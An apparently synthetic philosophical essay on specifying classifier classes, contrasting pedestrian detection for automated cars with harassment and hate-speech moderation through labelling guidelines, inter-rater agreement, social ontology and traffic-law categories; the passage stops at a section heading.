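# Physical kinds and socially constituted categories in classifier specification

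## What a classifier's class definition has to settle

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a message, to one of a fixed set of classes. Specifying a classifier means stating what belongs in each class. Some classes have members that exist whatever anyone believes. For example, a person crossing the road in front of a car is there even if nobody has noticed. Other classes, such as harassment and hate speech, seem to have members only because people hold norms about how they may treat one another. Engineers specify both kinds of class with a written definition and a large collection of hand-labelled examples. It is an open question whether this method works as well for the second kind as for the first.

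A pedestrian detector and a text filter show the contrast. The detector marks each person in images from an automated car's cameras, often using radar measurements as well, so that the planning software can brake or steer. The text filter classifies a message so that a platform can remove it or pass it to a human moderator. OpenAI offers such a filter to software developers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories, including harassment and hate, and the filter returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each.

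Either system can make two kinds of error. The detector produces a false positive when it marks a person where there is none, for instance on a billboard, and a false negative when it misses someone who is there. The filter produces a false positive when it flags a harmless message, such as a news report quoting a slur, and a false negative when it lets an abusive message through. To count these errors, people have to produce a list of right answers, which practitioners call the ground truth.

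### How a definition becomes ground truth

Building a classifier begins with a class definition, a written statement of what counts as a member of the class, including rules for hard cases. A labelling guideline turns the definition into instructions for labellers, the people who assign each example to a class. Engineers then train the classifier by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. They test it by comparing its outputs with the labels on examples not used in training.

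*InsightSeg* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026) reprints the pedestrian labelling guideline of the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Labellers mark everyone they can recognise as a pedestrian and at least partly see. They skip mannequins, statues, posters, reflections and people inside vehicles, but they do mark someone standing on the flatbed of a truck. The box drawn around a pedestrian includes an umbrella they are holding but not an object larger than two metres.

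Labels are less final than the phrase "ground truth" suggests. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers in automated driving and catalogued 18 recurring types of labelling error, from wrong classes to missing edge cases. Vats and colleagues limited one of their tests to 102 Waymo images whose labels followed Waymo's own guideline, because other labels in the collection did not. Without a written definition, no one could call those other labels mistaken.

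Ground truth can also be the share of labellers who apply a label. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes how Google trained its Perspective API, a commercial service that scores texts for toxicity. If three out of ten labellers found a text toxic, the correct score for that text was 0.3. If three out of ten labellers had seen a pedestrian in a blurred photograph, engineers would have attributed the disagreement to the blur, because a bystander in the street could have confirmed whether a pedestrian was there.

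Until recently, a written definition influenced a classifier only through the training labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier has no access to the policy behind its training examples and has to infer it from them. The models OpenAI released with that announcement instead take both the policy and the message as input and reason about whether the policy covers the message. Vats and colleagues do something similar with street images, giving a vision model the labelling guideline as text.

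The wording of a definition therefore matters more directly than it used to, although it does not fully determine a model's answers. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine language models on several collections of toxic text. They first gave each model only the name of the task, then added definitions, examples or automatically refined instructions. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. When the researchers supplied a definition from a different collection, the models' answers changed but their reported confidence did not drop, so a user could not detect a wrong definition from the confidence scores.

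### The perception triangle

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) describes perception as a triangle whose corners are a real-world situation, a concept and sensor data, which helps locate what can go wrong between a definition and a classifier's output. In the pedestrian case, the situation is a street with someone in it. The concept is a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, along with attributes that matter for driving, such as pose and activity. The data are camera images and radar returns.

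Each side of the triangle relates two corners. The mapping from concept to situation gives the concept its meaning by picking out which things in the world are instances of it. The sensory channel runs from the situation to the data. The perception algorithm runs from the data to the concept, taking in pixels and outputting the statement that a pedestrian is standing at a certain spot. That statement is always somewhat uncertain, and the algorithm may give some probability to walking when the pedestrian is standing still. Czarnecki and Salay borrow this treatment of uncertainty from engineering measurement, where the true value of a quantity is generally unknowable and engineers estimate the spread of values they could reasonably attribute to it.

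The triangle appears twice in machine learning, once for development, where human labellers interpret the recorded data, and once for operation, where the trained model interprets new data. Czarnecki and Salay find seven sources of uncertainty across the two triangles, numbered F1 to F7. They wrote only about cars; the right-hand column below extends their list to a text filter.

| Source of uncertainty | Pedestrian detector | Text filter |
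|---|---|---|
| F1, concept: people can read the definition in different ways | Is a construction worker a pedestrian? | Can abuse of men be hate speech? |
| F2, coverage: the development examples may leave out relevant situations | Few images of wheelchair users | Few messages in a regional dialect |
| F3, situation: its structure may hide the fact of interest | A parked van covers half the body | The insult alludes to an earlier quarrel |
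| F4, sensor: it may pass on too little information | The camera has low resolution | The filter receives the words without the speaker's identity |
| F5, labelling: labellers may disagree or slip | Some labellers mark a blurred figure, others skip it | Some labellers read a joke as an attack |
| F6, model: nobody knows exactly what it has learned | It may respond to any upright shape | It may respond to the mere name of a group |
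| F7, operation: conditions in use may differ from those in training | A camera has slipped out of alignment | New slang has appeared |

Most of these sources cause similar problems in both systems, and more data or better equipment helps. When OpenAI added 69,000 artificial sentences to the training data of an earlier filter, partly to reduce bias tied to demographic words, the filter's average score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The concept and the labelling need closer examination.

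Uncertainty about the concept comes first because it leads to other uncertainties. Developers who are unsure what the definition covers do not know which situations to collect (F2), and labellers who read it differently assign different labels (F5). Even "pedestrian" is defined inconsistently. Waymo's labellers count someone riding a kick scooter as a pedestrian, but Czarnecki and Salay's definition leaves out riders. Under the guideline for Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, labellers are to imagine that the human moves one metre and stops again, and to choose the label "person" only if the human would walk, which excludes someone on a scooter. Waymo and Cityscapes therefore classify the same rider differently, though nobody disputes what the rider is doing. One practitioner whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed recalled this doubt about scooters, and *RE for AI in Practice*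 (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports another doubt about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian.

According to Czarnecki and Salay, labellers may disagree because they do not fully grasp the concept, because the scene or the sensor hides something, or because they make mistakes. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) separates the first two causes with pictures of pedestrians. In one picture, a distant figure is too blurred for anyone to tell whether it is a person, and further frames from the same camera might help. A cyclist waiting at a traffic light is a different problem, because a sharper picture would not show whether "pedestrian" covers people sitting on stationary bicycles. Labellers need a rule for that, and the usual rule counts anybody with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. The two causes can also combine, since the foot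 is out of sight in some pictures. Schwirten and colleagues conclude that no finite set of rules will cover every imaginable case. They add that a longer guide introduces its own errors, because labellers cannot remember all of it.

### The triangle redrawn for text

At the data corner, a text filter receives exactly the characters that the speaker typed, but these are only part of the situation that a moderator has to judge. The moderator also has to consider who wrote the message, to whom, in reply to what, and under which shared expectations. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hate Speech Criteria* that researchers commonly have only the text and cannot determine the speaker's background, which matters because a member of a group may use a slur about that group to disarm it. *xList-Hate* (2026) adds that texts which quote, report or condemn hateful language contain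 the same words as texts that endorse it, and that ignoring the difference leads to systematic false positives. A platform could close some of these F3 and F4 gaps by giving the filter the whole conversation and the speaker's history.

The concept is harder to specify. OpenAI's public description of harassment is content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", which is circular. This description is a summary for developers, and OpenAI's labellers may well work from something longer. Definitions of physical categories can be circular too. Waymo's guideline begins with an instruction to mark whatever labellers can recognise as a pedestrian. A circular rule does little damage where labellers already agree on the clear cases, and Khurana and colleagues hold that hate speech also has clear cases.

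The two systems differ in what can replace a circular definition. For pedestrians, the replacement terms are persons, roads, vehicles, feet on the ground and a distance of two metres. The definitions of hate speech that *To Jev or Not?* (2026) collects from several datasets use phrases such as "hostile or malicious language" and language "intended to demean, humiliate or insult". A labeller needs much the same judgement to apply these phrases as to apply "hateful". One of the datasets also makes intent part of its definition, but intent is rarely visible in a text. For this reason, *xList-Hate* includes a question about likely harm: would a reasonable member of the targeted group feel attacked, threatened or demeaned because of their identity? To apply the concept, the labeller then has to judge how an imagined person would react, which the pedestrian guidelines do not require.

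Even after people agree on the words, someone has to choose the scope. Khurana and colleagues list five things a definition of hate speech should specify: which groups can be targets, whether these include socially dominant groups, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference to the group the text must contain, and which possible consequences count. They checked the definitions behind twenty English-language datasets. Eighteen named the target groups, four covered only non-dominant groups, and none made the speaker's identity a factor. Where the definitions do settle a question, they conflict. One definition in *To Jev or Not?* expressly excludes men, white people and heterosexuals as targets, whereas OpenAI's category covers hate based on gender, race or sexual orientation without that exception, so a message abusing men as men is hate speech only under OpenAI's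 definition.

The scooter rider case also involved a conflict over scope, so such conflicts do not by themselves set harm categories apart. But both sides of the scooter dispute can describe the disputed feature in physical terms and then choose a rule that suits the car. The dispute over hate speech may likewise be a choice of rule for a purpose, or one side could be mistaken about what hate speech is. Which of these is true depends partly on what makes an act hateful, and theories of social kinds disagree about that.

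### Measuring disagreement

Labellers' disagreement is the most accessible sign of trouble at the concept corner, and comparing pedestrians with harassment requires a common measure of it. Raw agreement misleads, because two people who label at random will still match some of the time. Fleiss' kappa subtracts that share:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains how to calculate agreement when each labeller puts every example into exactly one class. Each example's score is the proportion of labeller pairs that agree on it. If two of three labellers choose "harassment" and one does not, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the example scores one third. The observed agreement is the average score over all examples. The chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each class's share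 of all labels.

If observed agreement is 0.90 and chance agreement is 0.60, kappa is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. The labellers achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

The correction for chance agreement matters a good deal for harm categories, which are often rare. In one Twitter collection that Casanova and colleagues used, 5.8% of the messages are labelled hateful. Labellers who applied the label at that rate would agree by chance on about 89% of messages, so an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only about 0.08.

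Kappa measures only how consistent labellers are, so a high value doesn't show that their labels are correct. A low value can have several causes, including a vague definition, missing context or a tired labeller. Czarnecki and Salay propose disagreement statistics as one measure of conceptual uncertainty but pair them with further feedback from the labellers, which can help tell these causes apart.

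### Two forms of the question

To specify a class, people have to work out what makes something an instance, write the definition, collect labels, decide who may settle the boundary, and say what evidence would prove the definition wrong. For pedestrians each step is laborious and leaves some cases over, but engineers get far enough to build and test a detector. The question about harm categories can take either of two forms:

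- Does any step fail outright, so that no amount of money, labour or context would achieve for harassment what the step achieves for pedestrians?
- Or does every step still work at a higher cost, with longer rules, more information about each message, more labellers and more frequent revision?

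## What makes something a pedestrian or an act of harassment

A written definition can be wrong about a class only if something besides the definition determines what belongs in the class. For pedestrians, facts about people on roads determine this. Whether an act is harassment seems to depend partly on what people think about how they may treat one another, and it matters a good deal whose views count: the labeller's, the community's or an official's. Philosophers have drawn the relevant distinctions mostly for money, wars and recessions, but the distinctions also apply to harm categories with some adjustment.

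### Brute and institutional facts

The earth and the moon would attract each other even if there had never been any conscious beings, so their attraction is a brute fact. A piece of paper could not be a twenty-dollar bill in such a world. In *Social Ontology*, the philosopher John Searle (2006) points out that the paper's physics and chemistry are not enough to make it money, because people also have to regard such pieces of paper as money. Its status as money is an institutional fact, meaning that it holds because people collectively accept a rule.

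Searle calls the test of imagining a world without conscious beings "rough-and-ready", and pedestrians are an example of why. A world without conscious beings has no pedestrians, because pedestrians are conscious beings. But a person can be standing on a road whether or not anyone regards them as anything, so that fact doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it, even though it involves a mind.

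The rule behind an institutional fact has the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the United States (C), for example, a note from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y). Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first the wall keeps people out physically. After it has decayed to a line of stones, it still keeps people out as long as everyone accepts that they may not cross. The stones now work through their status, which consists of rights and duties. Searle's dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown, because it cannot represent the status that the rules give to the crossing.

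Rules about what counts as what can build on one another. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise can count as entering a contract. Similarly, certain characters count as a sentence, the sentence counts as an insult, and the insult may count as harassment when sent to a particular person after a particular quarrel. A text filter can learn a lot about insults and harassment from its training text, but the characters it receives do not alone determine whether a message is either one, because the rules also depend on context.

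Searle reserves the term "institutional fact" for facts that carry collectively recognised rights and duties, so whether harassment is one depends on the setting. When he said in a lecture that being a nerd was not such a fact, a student replied that at his high school it was, because classmates expected the nerd to help them with their homework. Similarly, in a company with a harassment policy, an act of harassment gives the target a right to complain and the employer a duty to respond. Between strangers on a website with no such policy, the same conduct might carry no recognised duties, yet most people would still call it harassment. The formula therefore fits harassment policies better than it fits harassment itself.

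Even where the formula fits, the resulting facts need not be matters of opinion. Searle separates two senses of "subjective". Money is subjective in its mode of existence, since human attitudes are part of what makes it money, but anyone who denies that a particular twenty-dollar bill is one is mistaken. "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is subjective in the other sense, because no fact independent of people's attitudes settles it. Developers who want a ground truth for harassment need it to be something people can be mistaken about, as they can about the bill.

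### Placing hate speech, harassment and defamation

Social categories differ in whether and how they depend on people's thoughts about them. In *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2015) sorts them by two questions, whether the kind exists only because people have thoughts about that kind, and whether each instance is an instance only because somebody thinks it is one. For a recession, both answers are no, since an economy can be in recession before anyone has the concept. For money, the first answer is yes, because people must have the concept of money, but the second is no. A bill that falls from the printing press through a crack in the floorboards is still money even if nobody has ever thought about it. For a permanent resident, both answers are yes, because the status requires a legal category and an official who has applied it to that person.

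Khalidi's examples do not include harm categories. The last column of the table places them, and each placement needs an argument.

| Does the kind depend on thoughts about it? | Does each instance depend on someone thinking it is one? | Khalidi's examples | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Recession, racism | Hate speech and harassment in the ordinary sense |
| Yes | No | Money, war | Defamation; a breach of a platform's harassment policy |
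| Yes | Yes | Permanent resident, prime minister | A post that a moderator has removed as hate speech |

Hate speech is the same kind of social category as racism. Racism requires some people to hold others in contempt as members of a group, but the racists may deny that they do so, and their victims may have no word for it. Searle has objected that racists assign a status to people, and that a status cannot exist unless someone represents it. Khalidi replies that racists have to represent race, not racism. His reply works equally well for speech, since someone who urges his neighbours to drive out a minority must have the idea of that minority but needs no idea of hate speech. A law or policy that lists protected groups does create a narrower category, hate speech under that rule. This category belongs with money because it could not have existed before the rule did.

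Harassment is harder to place. Suppose a man sends a former colleague forty messages after she has asked him to stop. The messages are harassment partly because of norms about who may contact whom and how often; forty messages from a worried parent might not be. People can hold these norms about contact without having the concept of harassment, so the ordinary category belongs in the first row of the table. The recipient's attitude also matters, but the relevant attitude is that she does not want the messages. She may never classify them as harassment, and may even blame herself for them. Nobody has to think that the messages are harassment for them to be harassment, which answers Khalidi's second question, whether somebody has to think that a thing is an instance of the kind.

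Defamation is, roughly, a false statement that damages someone's reputation and for which the law offers a remedy. People could ruin one another's reputations with lies before there were courts, but the legal wrong has conditions and defences that exist only because lawmakers and judges thought about defamation. The kind therefore depends on thoughts about it, though an individual instance does not, since a letter can be defamatory even if nobody ever sues over it. Amie Thomasson's point about contracts in *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003) supports this classification. She suggests that, under English law, a contract is what judges following the rules would regard as one, whether or not any judge has considered it.

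A moderator's decision to remove a post is like an official's decision about permanent residence. Even if officials wrongly believe that an applicant has a criminal record, their decision usually determines her status. Likewise, a post has the status "removed as hate speech" once the moderator removes it, even if the moderator misread it. A filter trained on past removals learns to predict this status, which can differ from whether the post was hate speech.

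Everyone can be wrong about an instance of the kinds in the first two rows. Searle imagined a Parisian cocktail party with more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz. He held that it was still a party and not a war, since part of being a war is that people think it is one. Khalidi disagrees, arguing that even if all the guests called it a party, a judge or a sociologist could correctly conclude that it had been a brawl, and that two countries can fight a war that neither recognises as one at the time. By the same reasoning, every labeller could label a message friendly banter when it was part of a campaign against its recipient. Unanimity among labellers is evidence about the message, as it is about a blurred pedestrian, but it does not make the label correct in either case.

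Khalidi also separates properties that go together by cause from properties that go together by convention. If a legislature required permanent residents to swim 100 metres underwater, all of them would be able to, but the connection would not merit sociological research. Similarly, if a platform writes "three messages after a request to stop" into its policy, every breach will have that feature by convention. If researchers found that harassment tends to silence its targets, that would be an empirical discovery. When a category is more like racism or recession, there is more to discover about it, and its definition can leave more out.

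The table does not settle whether a labeller can identify harassment from factual features alone. Recession and harassment share a row, but only calling something harassment implies that someone did wrong. Khalidi mentions, but sets aside, the view that social kinds differ from natural ones because they are evaluative or normative.

### Labellers, communities and officials

When people say that harassment is "subjective" or "socially constructed", they may mean any of three dependences. Each has its own test:

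- **On the labeller:** would the message stop being harassment if this labeller judged it differently?
- **On the community:** would it stop being harassment if the people involved lived under different norms?
- **On an official:** would it stop being harassment if a moderator or court ruled differently?

Whether a message is harassment can depend on a community's norms without depending on a labeller's judgment. In one office, for example, the staff might accept that nobody should keep messaging a colleague at night after being told to stop, and a man does so anyway. If the staff had accepted a different norm, perhaps because everyone there was on call, his message might have been unobjectionable. But a labeller on another continent who ticks "not harassment" doesn't change the norm, the colleague's request or the message. The labeller has made a mistake, like a bank clerk who takes a genuine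 banknote for a forgery.

*Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* applies the philosopher Brian Epstein's vocabulary to Searle's theory. Collective acceptance anchors a rule, meaning that it establishes which conditions count. Ordinary facts then ground each instance by meeting those conditions. For example, the fact that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued a certain bill grounds the fact that the bill is money, and people's acceptance of the rule anchors that condition. In the office, the staff's acceptance anchors the norm about messages at night, and the request and the later message ground the violation, while the labeller's opinion is neither an anchor nor a ground.

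A labeller who belongs to the community helps to sustain its norms, though one person's change of mind will rarely alter them. Developers can also make the target depend on labellers by design. For the Perspective API, the correct score for a text was the share of labellers who called it toxic, so a different panel could have produced a different score. The developers' choice of this measure does not show that toxicity is only a matter of labellers' opinions.

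Officials decide whether something has an official status, but they do not decide whether the underlying conduct occurred. Smit and Buekens, in *Is Somaliland a Country*, argue that institutions amend their judgements in response to regulatory pressure, not to describe things more accurately. If they are right, a platform that reclassifies a kind of post after a change in the law has changed what it permits, but not whether such posts had harassed users.

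### Response-dependence and the definition of toxicity

Some categories seem to depend on reactions more directly than through a norm. A property is response-dependent if its definition refers to how suitable people would react in suitable conditions:

x is offensive if and only if suitable people would object to x in suitable conditions.

This still differs from depending on a particular labeller. A labeller who is tired or does not know the language well is not judging in suitable conditions, so his failure to object does not prove that an act isn't harassment.

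The formula leaves open which side explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Similarly, a remark might be offensive because people object to it, or people might object because it is offensive. For money the order is fairly clear. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books summarises Searle's view as being that things are money because people treat them as money. For pedestrians the order is reversed. Waymo's labellers recognise a pedestrian because one is there, even though the company's circular instruction to them sounds response-dependent.

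It is disputed whether objections make a remark offensive or people object because it is already offensive. The regulars on a forum might hear so many racial insults that they no longer object to them. On the first view, called response-dependence, the insults are no longer offensive there, while on the second they still are and the regulars have become insensitive. A defender of response-dependence can answer that hardened regulars are not suitable judges. But then somebody has to say who is suitable, and "people who object to offensive remarks" would make the definition circular. The question in *xList-Hate* about how a reasonable member of the targeted group would feel raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to say who counts as reasonable.

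The Perspective API, built by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, shows how these choices affect a working classifier. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". This definition combines a judgement of the comment with a prediction about readers. The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. The definition will remain in the research that relied on it after the service closes. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool.

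Small changes in wording produce different categories. A press article in the AI Incident Database reports that the people who rated comments for Perspective used the phrase "likely to make you leave a discussion", whereas the public definition has "someone" in place of "you". If a comment gives each of 100 readers an independent 2% chance of leaving, it is unlikely to make any particular reader leave, but the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

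The definitions also differ in whether they use "and" or "or". Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, while the labelling scheme accepted either feature alone. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced the service, already used the looser version. It described scoring comments by their similarity to ones that people had called toxic "or" likely to make someone leave. A polite but very long lecture on parking rules, or a crude joke that everybody enjoys, could be toxic under the looser version but not under the public one.

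These two versions also suggest different answers to Socrates' question. With "and", the natural reading is that readers leave because the comment is rude, and their leaving shows that the rudeness is serious. With "or", a comment can be toxic purely because readers leave. Labellers applied the "or" version to produce the classifier's training data, but users understood the classifier through the "and" version.

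Hartmann and colleagues go further and doubt that toxicity consistently drives people away. They cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Saveski and colleagues (2021) found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to produce larger and deeper trees of replies. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the definition treats something that varies with the reader as a property of the text.

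The evidence counts against a single effect on all readers. It counts less against the word "someone", because total engagement can rise while a few people leave for good, and those few may be the targets. Variation between readers does not rule out a response-dependent definition, provided that the definition specifies whose responses count, and that choice will make a difference. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people in which those who had experienced harassment, and groups historically at risk of it, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Tuning a classifier to individual users improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Knowing who the reader is can make a reaction predictable, but the survey could not show which readers' reactions ought to define the category.

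### Whether a community can be wrong about its own categories

If a community's acceptance makes the rules for a category, perhaps the community cannot be mistaken about them. Thomasson gives a careful argument for a version of this. About a natural kind such as gold, she says, everyone could be ignorant of all the conditions that make something gold, and everyone's beliefs about those conditions could be false. She denies both possibilities for institutional kinds. Her starting point is a principle about any such kind K:

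x is K if and only if there are conditions C such that the community accepts that whatever meets C is K, and x meets C.

Suppose a community accepts certain conditions as enough to make a bill money. The principle implies that any bill meeting those conditions is money, so the community cannot be wrong that they are enough. It also implies that if any money exists, the community must accept some set of sufficient conditions for being money, so it cannot be wholly ignorant of what makes something money.

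Thomasson limits this protection to conditions that the community accepts as sufficient, so the community can still be wrong about which conditions are necessary. The protection belongs to the community as a whole, so an individual member can err, and outsiders can be wrong about everything. A community may also misunderstand why its rules hold, for example by believing that God appointed its king. By this argument, whatever a platform accepts as sufficient for a breach of its policy is sufficient. A labelling contractor outside the platform's rule-making community has no such guarantee and has to learn the policy as an anthropologist would learn foreign customs.

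Guala (2010) disputes the argument even for money. In *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, he maintains that the theory of collective acceptance does not imply this infallibility, and that infallibility does not fit how money exists. In *Money and Mental Contents*, Vooys and Dick describe the underlying dispute as being over whether money is whatever people believe to be money or whatever acts like money. Khalidi illustrates the second view with money made of ice, which would not work in a warm country, whatever people had agreed.

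Thomasson also says that her principle does not apply to recessions or racism, because both can exist without anyone accepting conditions for what counts as a recession or as racist. She calls such kinds opaque. Everyone in a society can be ignorant of them, and social scientists may have to discover that they exist.

It therefore matters whether harassment is opaque. Suppose everyone in an office, including the women, accepts that a manager may comment on women's bodies. If harassment works like money, and the comments meet no condition that the office accepts as sufficient for harassment, then they are not harassment. If it works like racism, the comments are harassment even though nobody recognises them as such. People looking back on such offices usually say that the comments were harassment at the time, not that they became harassment later. This favours the comparison with racism, although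 these people could be applying today's norms to the past.

The comparison also raises a problem for the phrase "a community's norms". If an office's own accepted norms decided what harassment is, its staff could abolish harassment by lowering their standards. Anyone who finds that absurd has to appeal to the norms of a wider community, to the harm done, or to what people are owed whether or not anyone accepts it. A definition drawn from a survey of current attitudes would work for an office that could not be wrong about what harassment is. It could fail badly if harassment is opaque, meaning that people can be mistaken about what counts as harassment, because the survey would record their mistakes too.

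### People who react to their classification

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a different line between human categories and natural ones, based on a loop that affects people but not quarks. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) describes the loop's two phases. People change in response to a classification, and experts then revise the classification because the people no longer fit it. Hacking's example is schizophrenia. Doctors at first treated auditory hallucinations as a minor symptom, and patients reported them freely. Some thirty years later, hallucinations seemed universal among patients, so experts made them a major criterion. As the diagnosis became less fashionable, patients stopped reporting them, and experts gave them less weight again.

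Critics have also found loops in non-human kinds. Laimann reports Khalidi's earlier example of domestic dogs, in which people bred the animals they classed as tame, the offspring became tamer, and people revised their categories from wolf to dog and later to separate breeds. Hacking answered that dogs do not know how people classify them. But he had also allowed that young children can take part in a loop through their families without knowing how they are classified, so awareness cannot be essential. Tsou (2025) adds that some classified human conditions remain stable despite the feedback, and that some of these classifications still support reliable predictions.

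Laimann accepts much of the criticism but thinks both sides have misidentified the problem. Scientists cope well with things that change, provided they understand how the changes come about. Water boils at different temperatures under different pressures, and this doesn't count against "water" as a category. Many human kinds, in her view, are troublesome because they are capricious, meaning that their members behave in ways existing theory can't account for. This happens because such a kind often combines a base kind with a social status, and researchers have difficulty telling which of the two explains a given change or lack of change.

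Harassment fits this description fairly well. Its base is a pattern of hostile or unwanted conduct, and being known as a harasser is a status that carries penalties. People change their wording to avoid those penalties, and Hartmann and colleagues consider new slurs and coded language a good reason for having retrained Perspective's model. But a filter's developers can respond to a new code word by collecting new examples without changing the definition. In *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds*, Hauswald (2016) distinguishes between loops that change individuals, the category people use, and the kind itself. Coded insults belong to the loops that change individuals. The category changes only if people also revise what they mean by harassment, for instance after seeing that a rule against repeated messages has led abusers to send a single message from each of many accounts.

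Pedestrians also have a status, since traffic law gives them rights of way, and they can react to classification. If they learn that automated cars always brake for them, some may step into the road more readily, and engineers will have to update their predictions. These people are still pedestrians under the old definition, because it refers to where a person is and how they are travelling. Looping is therefore likely to force more frequent revisions to a definition of harassment, particularly where people have a motive to stay just outside it, but it does not make harassment impossible to specify.

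### The choice of a boundary

Both classes also depend on people's aims. Ingo Brigandt argues in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’* that philosophers should study every kind together with the human aims that lead people to refer to it. The world contains far more divisions than anyone has a use for, so aims determine which kinds are worth naming. They also determine where the best boundary lies. For Brigandt, the relevant aims include ethical and political ones, and they may have to reflect the values of the people a classification affects, such as patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. Different aims for the same kind can conflict, with one favouring a wider boundary and another a narrower one.

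People with different purposes can draw the boundaries of "pedestrian" and "harassment" differently without either side being mistaken about the facts. Engineers who only want the car to avoid hitting anybody can put kick-scooter riders and walkers in one class, but engineers who want to predict how fast someone will cross the road have a reason to separate them. Similarly, people who want to protect targets of harassment may define it broadly, while those who want to leave room for angry argument may define it more narrowly.

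On Brigandt's view, therefore, people draw the boundaries of both "pedestrian" and "harassment". *Natural Kinds Mind Independence and Defeasibility* (2019) explains that this need not worry a realist, because people's interests always guide which phenomena they choose to classify, and this choice is not the sort of dependence on minds that threatens objectivity. The two categories still differ in how labellers apply them. Once Waymo has decided to count scooter riders as pedestrians, labellers can settle most cases by looking at the street. But if a platform decides that harassment includes repeated unwelcome contact, its labellers still have to find out what the people in the conversation regard as welcome and which norms they can hold one another to.

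## Traffic law and convention in perception classes

A labeller can see whether someone is standing in the street, but an automated car must also respond lawfully to what it detects. For example, it must give way to people at a crossing but not to a wild animal there. Traffic law attaches such duties to kinds of object, so a car's classes may have to follow legal categories as well as physical ones. If they do, "pedestrian" is not a purely physical class, and the contrast with harassment is weaker than it first appears.

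### Object classes derived from traffic law

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, worked out which classes a car would need in order to obey traffic rules, using the German road traffic regulations as their example. They built up the classes in three steps, covering law, collision safety and perception.

For the legal step, they listed everything the regulations require of the car and divided each requirement among the objects it mentions. One rule obliges vehicles to let pedestrians cross the carriageway at pedestrian crossings. The car therefore has a duty to give way to the pedestrian. It also has to perceive the carriageway, although the rule requires no action towards the carriageway itself. Each kind of object ends up with a set of requirements, R, and the sets determine the categories:

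a and b belong to the same legal category if and only if R(a) = R(b)

A tree and a wall can share a category on this test because a driver has the same duties towards both. A specific kind inherits the requirements of the general kind above it, so all the requirements for vehicles apply to buses, which may also have their own.

Mori and colleagues then arranged the categories in a tree. Objects with no requirements are at the root, and every other category has all the requirements of the one above it, plus more. Where a category could go in several places, they chose the one where ignoring the added requirements would bring the heaviest penalty under German law. The tree has 39 legal categories on seven levels, including one for objects with no regulation. About half cover things that a car does not collide with, such as locations.

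The regulations forbid harming people but do not rank collisions by how bad they are. In the safety step, the researchers therefore split categories whose members differ in how severe or likely a collision with them would be. They separated vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, from vehicles with crush zones, and obstacles likely to cause injury from other obstacles. They also separated things that may move erratically, such as animals. This step added only six categories, because the legal requirements already reflected many of the differences.

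The perception step added classes that people and cameras can tell apart, so trees and walls are separate again. Of the added classes, 55 came from the wording of the regulations and 25 from benchmark datasets, the public collections of labelled examples that researchers use to train and compare detectors.

The finished tree matched the benchmark datasets poorly. The largest set of classes that Mori and colleagues found had 23 classes for detecting objects in traffic and 66 for labelling individual pixels. They count 80 perceptual categories in their results and 100 in their discussion, both more than either benchmark. They conclude that current datasets take too little account of law and safety. The mismatch matters because most confusions between legal categories would lead directly to a broken rule. Mori and colleagues looked for cases in which a car could default to a cautious guess when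 the category was uncertain, and accepted only two.

Mori and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme still needs testing for its usefulness in driving, and that another country's regulations might produce a different tree. The second limitation shows how much the legal categories depend on convention. If lawmakers repealed every rule that applies only to buses, the scheme would group buses with vehicles in general, even though nothing on the street had changed. Like money in Khalidi's classification, the legal categories exist because people thought of them, but a particular bus belongs to its category whether or not anyone has noticed it.

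### Who counts as a pedestrian

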